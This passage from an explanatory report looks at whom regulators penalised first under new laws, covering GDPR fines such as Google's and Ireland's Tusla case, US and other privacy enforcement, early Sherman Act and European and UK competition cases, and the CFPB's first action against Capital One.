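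The CNIL's announcement, republished by the EDPB as *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), explains why France could act. When the CNIL began proceedings, Google's Dublin office had no power to decide how Android and new Google accounts handled people's data, so Google had no main establishment in the EU for this purpose. Without one, there could be no lead authority. Any national authority could therefore take the case, and France already had the complaints.

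The investigation was simple. In September, the CNIL went through the steps a user takes to create a Google account while setting up an Android phone. It found that users sometimes needed five or six actions to reach important information, such as details about location tracking. The setting for personalised ads was behind a "More options" button and switched on by default. To create an account, users also had to agree to everything in Google's privacy policy at once, although the GDPR requires separate consent for each purpose.

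The CNIL fined Google on 21 January 2019, 241 days after the first complaint. It based the amount on the seriousness of the breaches, which were still going on, and on Android's importance in France. The case moved faster than is usual for a company of this size because the evidence was visible on a phone screen and no other authority had to approve a draft decision.

Bird & Bird's *First French GDPR sanction Google fined EUR50 million by CNIL* reports that the same groups also filed complaints against Facebook, Apple, Amazon and LinkedIn. The Amazon and LinkedIn cases are a useful comparison because those companies, unlike Google, had lead authorities. By the CMS database's dates, Luxembourg fined Amazon in July 2021 and Ireland fined LinkedIn in October 2024. Both cases grew out of La Quadrature du Net's complaints. Amazon's took more than three years and LinkedIn's more than six.

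The most prominent first fine in Europe is weak evidence that regulators prefer prominent targets, because campaigners chose Google and a gap in the lead-authority system let the French regulator, the CNIL, finish quickly. The CNIL's own choices mainly affected the speed of the case and the size of the fine.

### Why Ireland fined a child agency before Twitter

Ireland is missing from the list because its Data Protection Commission (DPC) issued no GDPR fine until 2020. Daigle and Khan report that the DPC did have investigations open into Facebook, Google, Apple, Amazon, Twitter and Verizon in the law's first two years.

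In spring 2020, the DPC issued its first fine, €75,000 against Tusla, Ireland's child and family agency. Tusla had disclosed information about children to people who shouldn't have had it, including an alleged abuser. The DPC fined Tusla twice more that year and also fined University College Dublin and a maternity hospital in Cork. In December, it fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach too late.

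Part of the gap between the Tusla and Twitter fines was procedural. Tusla's conduct affected people in Ireland, so the DPC could decide the case alone. Twitter had users all over the EU, so the DPC had to send its draft decision to the other authorities. It did so in May 2020, the same month the press reported the first Tusla fine. Some of the authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board had to settle the dispute. If the DPC could have decided both cases alone, the two fines might have come within weeks of each other.

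The same procedure can change the size of a fine. Daigle and Khan describe how the DPC proposed to fine WhatsApp €50 million, eight countries objected, and the Board told the DPC to reconsider. The final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million.

Privacy advocates attributed the wait to Ireland being friendly to the companies it hosted. The lead-authority procedure explains the last seven months of the Twitter case, but not the two years in which the DPC produced no draft decision against any large technology firm. When it did produce one, the case was fairly simple, about whether a company had reported a breach on time. A cautious regulator would start with such a case to avoid a long, expensive fight, whether or not it also favored Ireland's big employers.

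### What the early statistical studies found

There were few first fines, so it helps to know whether later cases looked similar. Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020) examined 154 decisions in *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines*, which they believed was the earliest statistical work on GDPR fines. Most of the fines were between about €400 and €163,000, with a few in the millions.

*The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) covers an extended sample of 294 decisions, about 73% of those in the CMS database on 24 September 2020. About 67% of the decisions cited Article 5, which sets out the general principles, or Article 6, which requires a legal ground for using data, or both. Article 32, on security, was the third most cited. Barreiro, Knuddels and Google broke the same kinds of rule. None of the decisions cited Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions about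 people.

The larger study also found that the GDPR articles cited explained about 14% of the variation in the size of fines. Adding the country, the year and the target's sector raised this to 51%, with nearly all of the improvement coming from country and year. The size of a fine thus depended heavily on which authority imposed it and when. But the study had no measure of company size or revenue, only broad sectors such as "telecommunications" and "private sector", so it can't show whether regulators treated large firms more harshly.

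The smaller study reports that fines were only about 1.5% higher in decisions citing the security article than in others, which seems to understate the result. Its model predicts the natural logarithm of the fine, so a coefficient of 1.52 means a fine about 4.6 times as high. If the estimate is right, authorities took security failures considerably more seriously than the paper suggests.

The samples also cover countries unevenly. Spain is heavily represented and Germany is probably underrepresented. The researchers left out Portugal's decisions, including the one on the hospital, because they couldn't process scanned documents.

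Daigle and Khan's later, larger dataset shows a similar pattern in the rules cited. Of the fines above €10,000 up to December 2021, 70.8% cited at least one of the articles on basic principles. US companies accounted for more than 80% of the total value of these fines, but Daigle and Khan list only 14 fines on US firms, about 3% of all fines above €10,000.

### How totals and targets have shifted since

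In the GDPR's first year, fines across Europe came to about €56 million, and Google accounted for nearly 90% of that. Nieman Lab reports that Germany had issued 75 fines totalling €449,000, an average of about €6,000. More than a dozen countries had apparently issued none, though the list of first actions suggests this count missed a few fines.

By December 2021, fines totalled €1.32 billion, mostly because of those on Amazon and WhatsApp. CMS describes 2018 as an "orientation phase" in which fines were few and, except for the Portuguese hospital's, small. It considers big technology companies the regulators' main focus from 2022.

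DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts total fines at €7.1 billion by January 2026. Ireland, which had fined nobody in the first year and a half, accounts for €4.04 billion of that. CMS's total for March 2026 is about €1 billion lower. Most of the difference is the €746 million Amazon fine, which DLA Piper counted before the Luxembourg court set it aside. DLA Piper's French figures may also include fines under other privacy rules.

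CMS attributes 1,048 of the 2,685 fines in its database to Spain, where the average fine is much lower than in most other countries. The Spanish authority has fined a single telecommunications company more than 80 times. Small, repetitive cases have continued alongside the billion-euro ones, and CMS (2026) reports that authorities are now paying more attention to everyday matters such as privacy notices, online tracking and employee monitoring.

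## Who did privacy regulators outside the GDPR penalise first?

Privacy regulators outside the GDPR also started with a mix of famous and obscure targets. Their early cases include Sephora, Honda, a group of four health centres in Maryland, a tiny Brazilian telemarketer and South Africa's justice department. Most of the breaches were easy to prove, and several of the targets had ignored a regulator's demand to fix the problem.

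The table lists first penalties under privacy laws in four countries, plus three early actions that involved no formal penalty (GeoCities, Providence and Allstate).

| Date | Authority and law | Target | Sum | How the case began | Widely known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1998 | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), consumer protection | GeoCities | None | Unknown | Yes |
| Apr 2001 | FTC, children's privacy | Girls' Life, BigMailbox, Looksmart | $100,000 in all | Unknown | No |
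| Jul 2008 | US health department, health privacy | Providence | $100,000 settlement | Self-report and complaints | Regionally |
| Feb 2011 | US health department, health privacy | Cignet | $4.3 million | Complaints | No |
| Apr 2016 | Singapore's data protection commission | K Box and three others | S$50,000 for K Box | Leak published online | Locally |
| Aug 2022 | California attorney general, consumer privacy | Sephora | $1.2 million | Sweep of retailers | Yes |
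| Jul 2023 | South Africa's Information Regulator | Justice department | R5 million | Security breach | Yes |
| Jul 2023 | Brazil's data protection authority | Telekall | R$14,400 | Complaint | No |
| Nov 2024 | California privacy agency, data brokers | Growbots, UpLead | $69,800 in all | Check of registrations | No |
| Jan 2025 | Texas attorney general, consumer privacy | Allstate | Lawsuit only | Attorney general's investigation | Yes |
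| Mar 2025 | California privacy agency, consumer privacy | Honda | $632,500 | Review of car makers | Yes |

### The FTC's first internet cases

GeoCities let people build personal home pages. When the FTC announced its case in August 1998, the site had more than 2 million members and was the third most visited from people's homes. Its sign-up form asked for optional details such as income and marital status, which GeoCities promised not to release without permission. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had passed this information to outside companies, which used it to target members with offers.

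GeoCities paid nothing, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. The company accepted an order to change its practices, and each later breach of that order could have cost it $11,000. An order without a fine deters other companies mainly through publicity, which is a good reason to choose a well-known site. Jodie Bernstein, the FTC's head of consumer protection, called the case "a message to all Internet marketers". Commissioner Orson Swindle voted to make the order final, but warned that his vote didn't necessarily mean he would support the same requirements for other sites.

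The FTC started much smaller with children's privacy. From April 2000, a new law required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC says it published guidance, ran seminars and e-mailed scores of children's sites about the rules. A year after the law took effect, the FTC announced penalties of $30,000 for the operators of girlslife.com, a site for girls aged 9 to 14, and $35,000 each for BigMailbox and Looksmart.

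The cases were separate, but girlslife.com had worked with both of the other companies to offer children free e-mail accounts and message boards. An investigator could have found most of the breaches by reading the sites' privacy policies and filling in their forms.

The FTC's official case list, *Children's Privacy*, places Toysmart.com in July 2000, before the first three cases of 2001, but the FTC describes those three as the first with civil penalties. Better-known brands came next. In October 2001, the toy and stationery company Lisa Frank agreed to pay $30,000 to settle FTC charges. According to a chronology of FTC announcements, the company had disregarded recommendations from the Better Business Bureau's children's unit. The makers of Jolly Time popcorn and Etch A Sketch followed in 2002, then Hershey and Mrs. Fields in 2003, with the largest penalties up to that point. The FTC may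 have wanted to test the law on small companies first, or the larger cases may have taken longer.

### Health privacy and the clinic that didn't answer

The US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) took effect in April 2003. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reached its first formal settlement more than five years later, with Providence, a health system based in Seattle. Unencrypted tapes, disks and laptops holding the records of more than 386,000 patients had been lost or stolen in 2005 and 2006. Providence reported the thefts to HHS and warned its patients, as state law required, and more than 30 people then complained. Providence paid $100,000, about 26 cents per patient. HHS said Providence's cooperation had made a formal penalty unnecessary.

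Cignet ran four health centres in Maryland, according to Proskauer's *Cignet Proves That It Is Bad to Violate the HIPPA Privacy Rule* (2011). In 2008 and 2009, it failed to give 41 patients copies of their medical records, which some of them needed to see other doctors. The patients complained to HHS. According to HHS's *Notice of Proposed Determination*, the department wrote to Cignet, telephoned repeatedly and issued a subpoena, but Cignet didn't respond. HHS then went to court, where nobody from Cignet appeared, and the judge ordered Cignet to hand over the records. In April 2010, Cignet delivered 59 boxes containing the missing records and those of about 4,500 other people, which HHS hadn't asked for and Cignet had no right to disclose.

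The resulting penalty was the first that HHS imposed for a breach of the privacy rule, rather than agreeing a settlement, and far more of it was for failing to cooperate than for the original breach. HHS charged $100 per patient per day for withholding records, or about $1.35 million. The minimum for failing to cooperate was $50,000 per complaint per day, which would have come to about $374 million, but a legal limit of $1.5 million a year reduced it to $3 million for two years. Altogether, Cignet's penalty came to about $106,000 for each patient whose records it had withheld.

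Workplace Privacy Report's *HHS First Civil Penalty Under HIPAA Is $4.3 Million* (2011) notes that HHS based the amount on limits that Congress had recently raised. Under the old limits of $25,000 a year for each type of breach, HHS could have fined Cignet at most about $125,000 for the same conduct. Weak powers, as well as HHS's preference for settling, may therefore help explain why it took nearly eight years to impose a penalty.

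### Are health privacy penalties rarer than GDPR fines?

In *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, Park and Hastings (2025) count 22 health privacy penalties under HIPAA in 2022, including settlements, among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, and 493 GDPR fines among 36.7 million companies. On these figures, an organisation's chance of a penalty that year was between 1 in 114,000 and 1 in 136,000 under HIPAA and about 1 in 75,000 under the GDPR.

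The difference between the two laws is too small to trust. Only about 460,000 of the health organisations are hospitals, medical practices, insurers and the like. The rest are their contractors, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. Counting only the 460,000 gives a rate of 0.48 penalties per 10,000 organisations, more than three times the GDPR rate.

The GDPR rate is also flawed because the count of companies includes those in Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia, where the GDPR isn't national law. Leaving them out raises the rate to 0.15. The true rate could be several times higher than that, because the fines come from the public CMS database, which seems to contain only about one in five fines.

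Park and Hastings also convert these rates into "success rates" of 92% for HIPAA and 87% for the GDPR by multiplying the share of penalised organisations by 10,000 and subtracting the result from one. This treats every organisation without a penalty as compliant, and the multiplier is arbitrary. If it were 100,000, the GDPR's success rate would be minus 34%. The percentages are therefore not a useful measure of compliance, but the underlying counts show that publicly recorded penalties are extremely rare under both laws. A typical violator probably never receives one, so the few that do are likely to be unusual in some way, as Cignet was.

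### Sephora, the data brokers and Honda

California's attorney general has enforced the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) since July 2020 and announced the first settlement, with the cosmetics chain Sephora, in August 2022. The act lets people tell a business to stop selling their personal information. It applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as high revenue or data on a large number of people, so a small shop was unlikely to be the first target.

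Sephora's case came from a check of over 100 online retailers, according to Hunton's *First CCPA Enforcement Action Settlement Announced by California AG*. The attorney general was testing whether they obeyed the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks every site a person visits not to sell their data. An investigator can test this fairly easily from outside by turning the signal on, visiting a shop's website and watching whether it still sends data to advertising companies.

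The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora ignored the signal, didn't tell customers it was selling their data, and failed to fix these problems within the 30 days the law then allowed. Inside Privacy's *California Attorney General Announces First CCPA Settlement* quotes the complaint's description of a sweep of "large retailers", so the attorney general had limited the field to big companies before testing any of them. Sephora could then have avoided a penalty by fixing its website in time. It is unclear how many other retailers also missed the deadline, so we can't tell whether the attorney general picked Sephora because it was well known.

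California also has a specialist regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, run by an appointed board. In January 2024 it took over the state's registry of data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. The Delete Act requires brokers to register by 31 January each year or face a penalty of $200 a day (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CPPA’s Enforcement Division to Review Data Broker Compliance with the Delete Act*, 2024).

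The California Privacy Protection Agency's first penalties were $35,400 for Growbots, a sales platform, and $34,400 for UpLead, which sells business data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers Will Pay California Privacy Agency Nearly $70,000* (2024). The agency's *Growbots Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2024) shows how simple such a case is. Growbots missed the deadline to register as a data broker and registered only after the agency contacted it. The penalty equals $200 for each of the 177 days the order covers, from 1 February to 26 July 2024. Growbots signed the order on 28 October, two days before the agency publicly announced that it was checking brokers' registrations.

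This daily rate is the same for brokers of any size. In January 2026, the agency fined Datamasters, a small marketing firm, $45,000 and S&P Global, a financial data giant, $62,600 for the same failure, according to Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown*. At $200 a day, those fines correspond to 225 and 313 days.

The rate also doesn't depend on how much harm a broker may have done. National Public Data had suffered a breach that reportedly exposed 2.9 billion records, but the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Brings Enforcement Action Against Florida Data Broker* (2025) describes a claim against it for only $46,000, for failing to register. The agency didn't bring a case against a broker under the broader CCPA until August 2026. It then ordered LocateSmarter to pay $116,490, partly for requiring people who wanted to opt out to give some digits of their Social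 Security numbers, according to the agency's *CalPrivacy Brings First Action Against a Data Broker Under Both the CCPA* (2026).

Honda was a more complicated target, though much of the evidence was on its website. It asked people for too much information before letting them opt out, and its privacy settings made refusing harder than accepting. It also shared data with advertising companies but could not produce proper contracts, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025). Kelley Drye calculates in *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* that $382,500 of the $632,500 fine was for 153 consumers at $2,500 each, the maximum for an unintentional violation.

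### Brazil, South Africa and Singapore

Brazil's data protection authority issued its first fine in July 2023, against Telekall, a telemarketing microenterprise, following a complaint that it was offering lists of voters' WhatsApp contacts for a local election campaign. The authority fined Telekall R$7,200 for using personal data without a legal basis and another R$7,200 for failing to cooperate, about $3,000 in total. Brazilian law caps each fine at 2% of a company's revenue in the country, so the authority couldn't have fined a firm this small much more.

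In the same month, South Africa's Information Regulator fined the country's justice department R5 million. The department had let its antivirus and intrusion detection software licences lapse, and in 2021 it suffered a security breach. In May 2023 the regulator ordered the department to renew the licences and discipline the officials responsible, then fined it when it failed to show that it had complied. The department was large and well known, but the regulator fined it for disobeying an order.

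Singapore's commission published its first decisions as a batch in April 2016, which makes its choice of targets easier to see. It fined four organisations and gave most of the others warnings. The largest fine, S$50,000, went to K Box, a karaoke chain, after somebody posted the details of about 317,000 of its members online. In penalising K Box, the commission also took into account that the company hadn't been forthcoming during the investigation. Metro, a department store, and Challenger, an electronics chain, received only warnings, so being well known in Singapore wasn't enough to get a company fined.

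### Visible breaches and ignored warnings

Some of the violations in these cases were visible to any outsider, such as a missing registration, an ignored opt-out signal or a children's site without a proper privacy policy. Others became public when data leaked or the organisation reported a loss, as with K Box and Providence. In both situations, the regulator does not have to start by searching a company's internal systems for an unnoticed problem. GeoCities is the main exception among the early cases, because the FTC had to establish what happened to people's data after they filled in the form.

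Cignet, Telekall, K Box and the South African justice department all made things worse by ignoring or frustrating the regulator. Sephora and Lisa Frank both had a chance to fix their problems before they were penalised. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid predicts this pattern, since it has regulators reserve fines for those they couldn't persuade.

But some laws produce this pattern automatically. Until 2023, California's attorney general had to give a business 30 days to fix a breach before enforcing the CCPA, so every company penalised in that period had failed to fix something. Texas has a similar rule. The Delete Act gave Growbots no such protection. Growbots registered after the agency contacted it but still paid a fine for every day it was late.

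### Do elected enforcers prefer famous names?

Comparing Sephora with Growbots suggests that politics might explain which companies regulators chose. An elected attorney general would pick a company that voters know so that they notice the case, while a specialist agency with an appointed board could start with little-known firms. The timing of the Sephora case fits this explanation. California's governor had appointed Rob Bonta as attorney general in 2021, and he announced the settlement eleven weeks before the general election of November 2022, in which he was running to keep the job.

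Texas also fits this pattern. In January 2025, its elected attorney general, Ken Paxton, filed the first lawsuit under the state's new privacy law, against the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity. Paxton alleged that they paid app developers to include software that tracked people's movements, and gathered driving data on more than 45 million Americans without proper consent. But with that many people affected, even an enforcer with no interest in publicity would probably have targeted Allstate early.

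Comparing the two California enforcers under the same law makes the explanation look much weaker. Growbots and UpLead broke the Delete Act, which is mostly about registration. Under the CCPA, which both enforcers apply, the attorney general began with Sephora and the agency began with Honda.

The agency had also looked at car makers before brokers. It announced a review of connected vehicles in July 2023, according to Kelley Drye, six months before it took over the broker registry. The Honda settlement came 20 months after that announcement, while the Growbots fine came nine months after the registration deadline. The agency fined obscure firms first largely because their cases were much simpler.

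Later cases make the two enforcers look even more alike. The agency has fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, according to InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement*, and the car rental company Hertz $1.55 million, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). FedEx agreed to pay the agency nearly $3 million, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. That is more than any of the attorney general's seven CCPA settlements up to February 2026, which Lowenstein's *CCPA Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists. The largest was Disney's, at $2.75 million, but the list also includes Tilting Point and Jam City, mobile game makers that few voters could name. The attorney general did also pursue another household name, Lyft, which agreed in October 2026 to pay $1.8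 million for not offering an opt-out in its app, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

Appointed enforcers elsewhere don't consistently start small either. The FTC, whose commissioners are appointed, began with GeoCities under one law and a girls' magazine site under another. Brazil's authority began with a microenterprise, and South Africa's with a government department. Two elected attorneys general are also very few to generalise from. If half of all first targets were household names, there would be a one-in-four chance that both attorneys general started with one.

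## Who was pursued first under competition law?

Regulators would be most likely to start with giants in competition law, because legislators often wrote it with particular giants in mind. The law forbids cartels, in which rivals agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and abuse of dominance, in which a firm uses great market power to shut out rivals or exploit buyers. It also lets authorities stop mergers that would seriously harm competition.

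The first American case was about household coal in Nashville, the first European fines were for a quinine cartel, and the first British fine was for a maker of morphine tablets. Authorities pursued giant companies later, though in Europe the gap was only eight days.

### Coal in Nashville

Congress passed the Sherman Act in July 1890 against the "trusts", the huge combinations that controlled products such as oil, sugar and whisky. The act made it a crime to restrain trade between states or to monopolise any part of it, with fines of up to $5,000 and up to a year in prison. The government could also ask a court to order a combination to stop breaking the act.

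*The First Decade of the Sherman Act* (Letwin, 1959) traces the first case to John Ruhm, the federal prosecutor in Nashville. A month after the act passed, Ruhm wrote to Attorney General William Miller about mine owners and dealers who had pushed the price of coal several cents a bushel above the price in Memphis. He also offered to look into Nashville's ice dealers.

The Nashville Coal Exchange was easy to prosecute. Its mines had agreed to sell only to member dealers, and the dealers to buy only from member mines. The exchange set prices and penalised anyone who disobeyed. In a second article under the same title, Letwin explains that the judge decided the case more or less by comparing the wording of the agreement with that of the act.

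In June 1891, in the first antitrust case, *United States v. Jellico Mountain Coal & Coke Co*, the US Circuit Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ordered the exchange's members to stop. It charged them two-thirds of the costs but imposed no fine. It dismissed the claim against Jellico Mountain itself because the evidence didn't show that the company belonged to the exchange.

Nashville had about 76,000 people in 1890, while the sugar trust sold to a country of about 63 million. If the chance of being pursued first were proportional to the number of people affected, the sugar trust would have been roughly 800 times as likely to come first as the Nashville coal exchange.

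How the Justice Department worked explains much of the difference. In 1890 it had 18 lawyers, no extra money for the new act and almost no investigators. Local prosecutors earned $200 a year in salary and about $4,000 in fees, which depended on how many cases they conducted, so they had a reason to avoid difficult ones. Miller mostly left decisions to them.

In 1891 a Boston newspaper editor asked Miller what he was doing about Standard Oil and the sugar trust. Miller replied that many people doubted the law was valid, so it had seemed best to test it in Tennessee first. That was a sensible strategy, although Ruhm, rather than Miller, had found the case.

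### The first eighteen cases

The Justice Department's own case list, *The Sherman Antitrust Law* (1912), has 18 cases from before Theodore Roosevelt became president in September 1901.

| Target | Cases | Eventual result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions and strikers | 5 | Four injunctions, one hung jury |
| Coal dealers and producers | 4 | Three won, one conviction reversed |
| Railroad associations | 2 | Both won in the Supreme Court |
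| Livestock exchanges | 2 | Both lost |
| Whisky and sugar trusts | 2 | Both lost |
| Lumber dealers | 1 | Lost |
| Cash register makers | 1 | Dropped |
| Cast-iron pipe makers | 1 | Won |

Of the 13 cases against businesses, two were against nationally notorious trusts and two against groups of major railroads. Most of the others involved regional trade associations. None was against Standard Oil, although Miller had told a prosecutor in Ohio to investigate it in 1891.

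Few of the act's supporters would have expected unions to be the largest group. The first union case arose from a general strike in New Orleans in 1892, and the court granted the injunction months after the strike ended. The other four came from the Pullman strike of 1894, when railway workers across much of the country refused to handle trains with Pullman cars.

Richard Olney, who succeeded Miller as Attorney General, had earlier refused to use the act against a union of lumber handlers. He objected to putting "the whole power of the federal government on one side" of a labour dispute. But during the Pullman strike his local prosecutors asked to use it, and the New Orleans ruling allowed it. According to Letwin, Olney would have preferred to rely on other laws. The strikers became a target because the government faced an emergency and already had a precedent.

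Fines took much longer. A court in Utah fined a Salt Lake City coal dealer named Moore in 1896, but an appeal court reversed the conviction because the prosecution had relied on the act's rules for territories and Utah had since become a state. The first collected fine on the government's list was $1,000 from the Federal Salt Company in May 1903, nearly 13 years after the act passed. The company pleaded guilty to a charge that Crane (2022), in *Appendix to Criminal Enforcement of Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, describes as monopolising salt in the western states through agreements that eliminated competition.

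### What losing the sugar case cost

The government first tried to prosecute a large trust in 1892, when it charged the officers of the whisky trust, which made about three-quarters of the spirits sold in the United States. A judge threw out the indictment because it didn't say that the trade crossed state lines, an omission the prosecutor blamed on a typist. The government corrected the indictment, but judges in three other districts refused to send the officers to Boston for trial, mainly because they held that buying up some 70 distilleries was not in itself a crime.

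In the same year, the American Sugar Refining Company, which by the government's figures made 65% of the country's refined sugar, bought four Philadelphia refineries that made another 33%. Miller sued to cancel the purchases. Olney inherited the case and doubted that the act could apply to such companies, but he wanted the Supreme Court to settle the question. He chose the sugar case because it was nearly ready for trial and the trust was very unpopular and as clearly a monopoly as any.

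The government lost *United States v. E.C. Knight Co* in the US Supreme Court in January 1895. The judges accepted that the company had gained nearly complete control of sugar refining, but held that refining was manufacture, not trade between states, so the act didn't apply. Olney wrote to his secretary that he had always expected to lose and had avoided prosecuting "under a law I believed to be no good".

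Olney's choice shows the danger of choosing a test case because of the defendant's reputation. Some critics blamed poor preparation, but Letwin suspects that no amount of evidence about the trust's sales would have helped, because the government had attacked the purchase of factories. The government did better in later cases against railroads and pipe makers, where it attacked agreements about trade itself.

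The earlier win in Nashville was little help. The coal dealers never appealed, so no higher court had endorsed the judge's reading of the act. In 1892 a judge in Minnesota dismissed charges against lumber dealers who had agreed to raise prices, because he thought competition would soon defeat them anyway. He ignored the Nashville decision, which had condemned such an attempt whether or not it worked. Lower courts had to follow the Supreme Court's sugar decision, however.

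The loss affected enforcement almost at once. A prosecutor in North Carolina wanted to charge the American Tobacco Company, and Olney told him to wait for the sugar decision. Once it came, Olney considered the matter closed. John Griggs, Attorney General from 1898 to 1901, repeatedly cited the decision when he turned down complaints. He began only one antitrust case. Meanwhile, by a contemporary estimate, businesses formed 87 consolidations in 1899, with an average capital of more than $20 million.

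The Supreme Court Historical Society's *United States v. E.C. Knight Company (1895)* describes the decade after the government lost that case as one with few cases against monopolies. But leaving out the Pullman strike, the government brought seven cases in the four and a half years before the decision and seven in the six and a half years after it, so the rate fell only from about 1.5 a year to about one. The targets changed more, as all seven later cases were against groups of separate firms and none was against a single giant manufacturer.

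Judson Harmon, who succeeded Olney as Attorney General, faced the same precedent and looked for ways around it. He took an old railroad case to the Supreme Court, which ruled for the government in 1897, and he authorised the successful suit against the pipe makers. Letwin therefore accepts that the sugar decision was a good reason for caution at first, but not by 1899, after the government had won several important cases. By then, he argues, the lack of enforcement was a policy. That seems right. The loss made one kind of case very hard to bring and gave a respectable excuse to officials who didn't want to bring the other kinds.

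In March 1902, within six months of Roosevelt taking office, his government sued Northern Securities, a giant company. The banker J. P. Morgan and the railroad owner James J. Hill had set it up to control two competing railroads in the Northwest. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in March 1904, almost 14 years after the Sherman Act passed.

Roosevelt's administration brought 44 cases in seven and a half years, compared with 18 in the previous eleven. The new policy began before the government's victory over Northern Securities, so that victory can't fully explain the increase. In February 1903 Congress also provided $500,000 for enforcement and let the Attorney General move important cases to the front of the queue.

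### Europe's quinine cartel

The Council of the European Economic Community's *Regulation No 17* (1962) gave the European Commission the power to fine firms that broke the Community's competition rules, but the Commission fined nobody for the next seven years. Its first important prohibition, in 1964, involved a famous German electronics maker, Grundig, which had given a French distributor, Consten, exclusive control of its territory. That decision carried no fine, and the Commission had not sought out Grundig, since a rival importer had complained and Grundig had then notified the agreement itself.

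A firm could notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask for an exemption, and the Commission couldn't fine it for carrying out the agreement as notified while the request was pending. Firms notified tens of thousands of agreements, and some waited years for an answer. *Agreements between manufacturers of glass containers* (1974) ruled on agreements that the firms had notified in October 1962, more than eleven years earlier.

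As a result, the Commission had a great deal of information about agreements for which it mostly couldn't impose fines. It could fine companies for secret agreements, but it knew very little about those, so it needed somebody else to uncover a cartel first.

In early 1967 the Commission obtained documents "of American origin" about an international cartel in quinine, a malaria drug, and quinidine, a related heart medicine. *Opinion of Mr Gand — Case 41/69 ACF Chemiefarma v Commission* (Gand, 1970), written by an adviser to the European Court of Justice, reports that the Commission inspected six producers in July and November 1967, sent them formal objections in July 1968, heard them in February 1969 and fined them on 16 July 1969. American prosecutors were pursuing the cartel too. A New York grand jury indicted one of the six, Boehringer Mannheim, in September 1968, according to another adviser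 to the European Court of Justice (1972) in a later case.

The cartel had a published export agreement that fixed terms for sales outside the Community, and secret "gentlemen's agreements", written but unsigned, that extended those terms to sales inside it. The firms agreed on prices and kept out of each other's home markets. The largest, a Dutch company known as Nedchem, argued that German and Dutch authorities had seen the agreements and not objected. Gand replied that nobody had shown them the secret ones, "and with good reason". The firms had also missed the Commission's notification deadline of November 1962, so they couldn't claim an exemption.

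The fines ranged from 10,000 to 210,000 units of account, each then worth one US dollar. Three small French firms received the lowest fines and accepted them. The other three appealed and contested almost every step of the procedure. They complained about the time limit for bringing a case, the make-up of an advisory committee and the lack of a Dutch translation of the hearing's minutes. A regulator's first fine is open to this kind of challenge because the courts have not yet ruled on its procedures. Gand rejected the procedural complaints but recommended cutting the three fines by a fifth.

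On 24 July, eight days after the quinine decision, the Commission fined a group of dye makers for coordinating price rises. It fined Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, three of the largest chemical companies in Europe, 50,000 units each, less than a quarter of Nedchem's fine. The Commission had plainly been working on the two cases at the same time. If it had decided the dye case slightly earlier, the first European competition fines would have gone to well-known companies, so the order of the fines is very weak evidence of whom the Commission preferred to pursue.

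### Famous firms and dominant firms

The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 took effect in March 2000. The first fine under it came in March 2001, when the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, fined Napp Pharmaceuticals £3.21 million. Napp sold slow-release morphine tablets, mostly for cancer patients. It gave hospitals discounts of more than 90%, which kept rivals out. It charged very high prices for the same tablets outside hospitals, where doctors tended to keep prescribing the brand that patients had started on.

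In July 2001 the OFT fined Aberdeen Journals, a newspaper publisher, about £1.3 million. The company had sold advertising in a free weekly paper at a loss to drive out the area's only competing free paper, whose publisher complained to the OFT.

Few people outside medicine knew Napp, and few outside north-east Scotland knew Aberdeen Journals. But both were powerful in their own markets, and the rule against abuse of dominance is about that kind of power. Four of the early cases show that companies often have it without being nationally famous.

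| Target | Market | Approximate share | Nationally known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville Coal Exchange | Coal for heating homes in Nashville | 80% | No |
| Whisky trust | Spirits in the US | 75% | Yes |
| Sugar trust | Refined sugar in the US | 98% after the purchases | Yes |
| Napp | Slow-release morphine in the UK | Over 90% | No |

These early cases don't show that regulators preferred to pursue giants. A ban on abusing dominance applies only to dominant firms, so a preference for giants would mean consistently choosing firms that dominate large, well-known markets over firms that dominate small ones.

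Aberdeen Journals was a local business, but it counts as large because it belonged to the Daily Mail and General Trust, one of Britain's biggest media groups. It could afford to appeal, and in March 2002 a tribunal set aside the OFT's decision because the regulator had not properly defined the market. The OFT then had to decide the case again.

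## Who did financial regulators penalise first under new rules?

Many financial regulators routinely inspect the firms they oversee, so they can find a breach without waiting for a complaint, leak or news story. That helped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), then a new American agency, to penalise one of the country's best-known credit card companies first. Older agencies applying new rules started with a wider mix of targets, including a software company, a mortgage lender and two small investment advisers.

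### Capital One and the new bureau

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people who borrow, save and make payments. It opened on 21 July 2011 and announced its first public enforcement action, against Capital One, on 18 July 2012.

The case concerned add-on products that Capital One's call-centre contractors sold to customers with low credit scores or low credit limits who phoned to activate a new card. One was "payment protection", which let customers skip minimum payments for up to a year if they lost their job or became disabled. According to the CFPB, the contractors led some customers to believe the products were free or compulsory, or would improve their credit scores. They also sold payment protection to people who were already unemployed and so couldn't get all its benefits, and signed up some customers without their consent.

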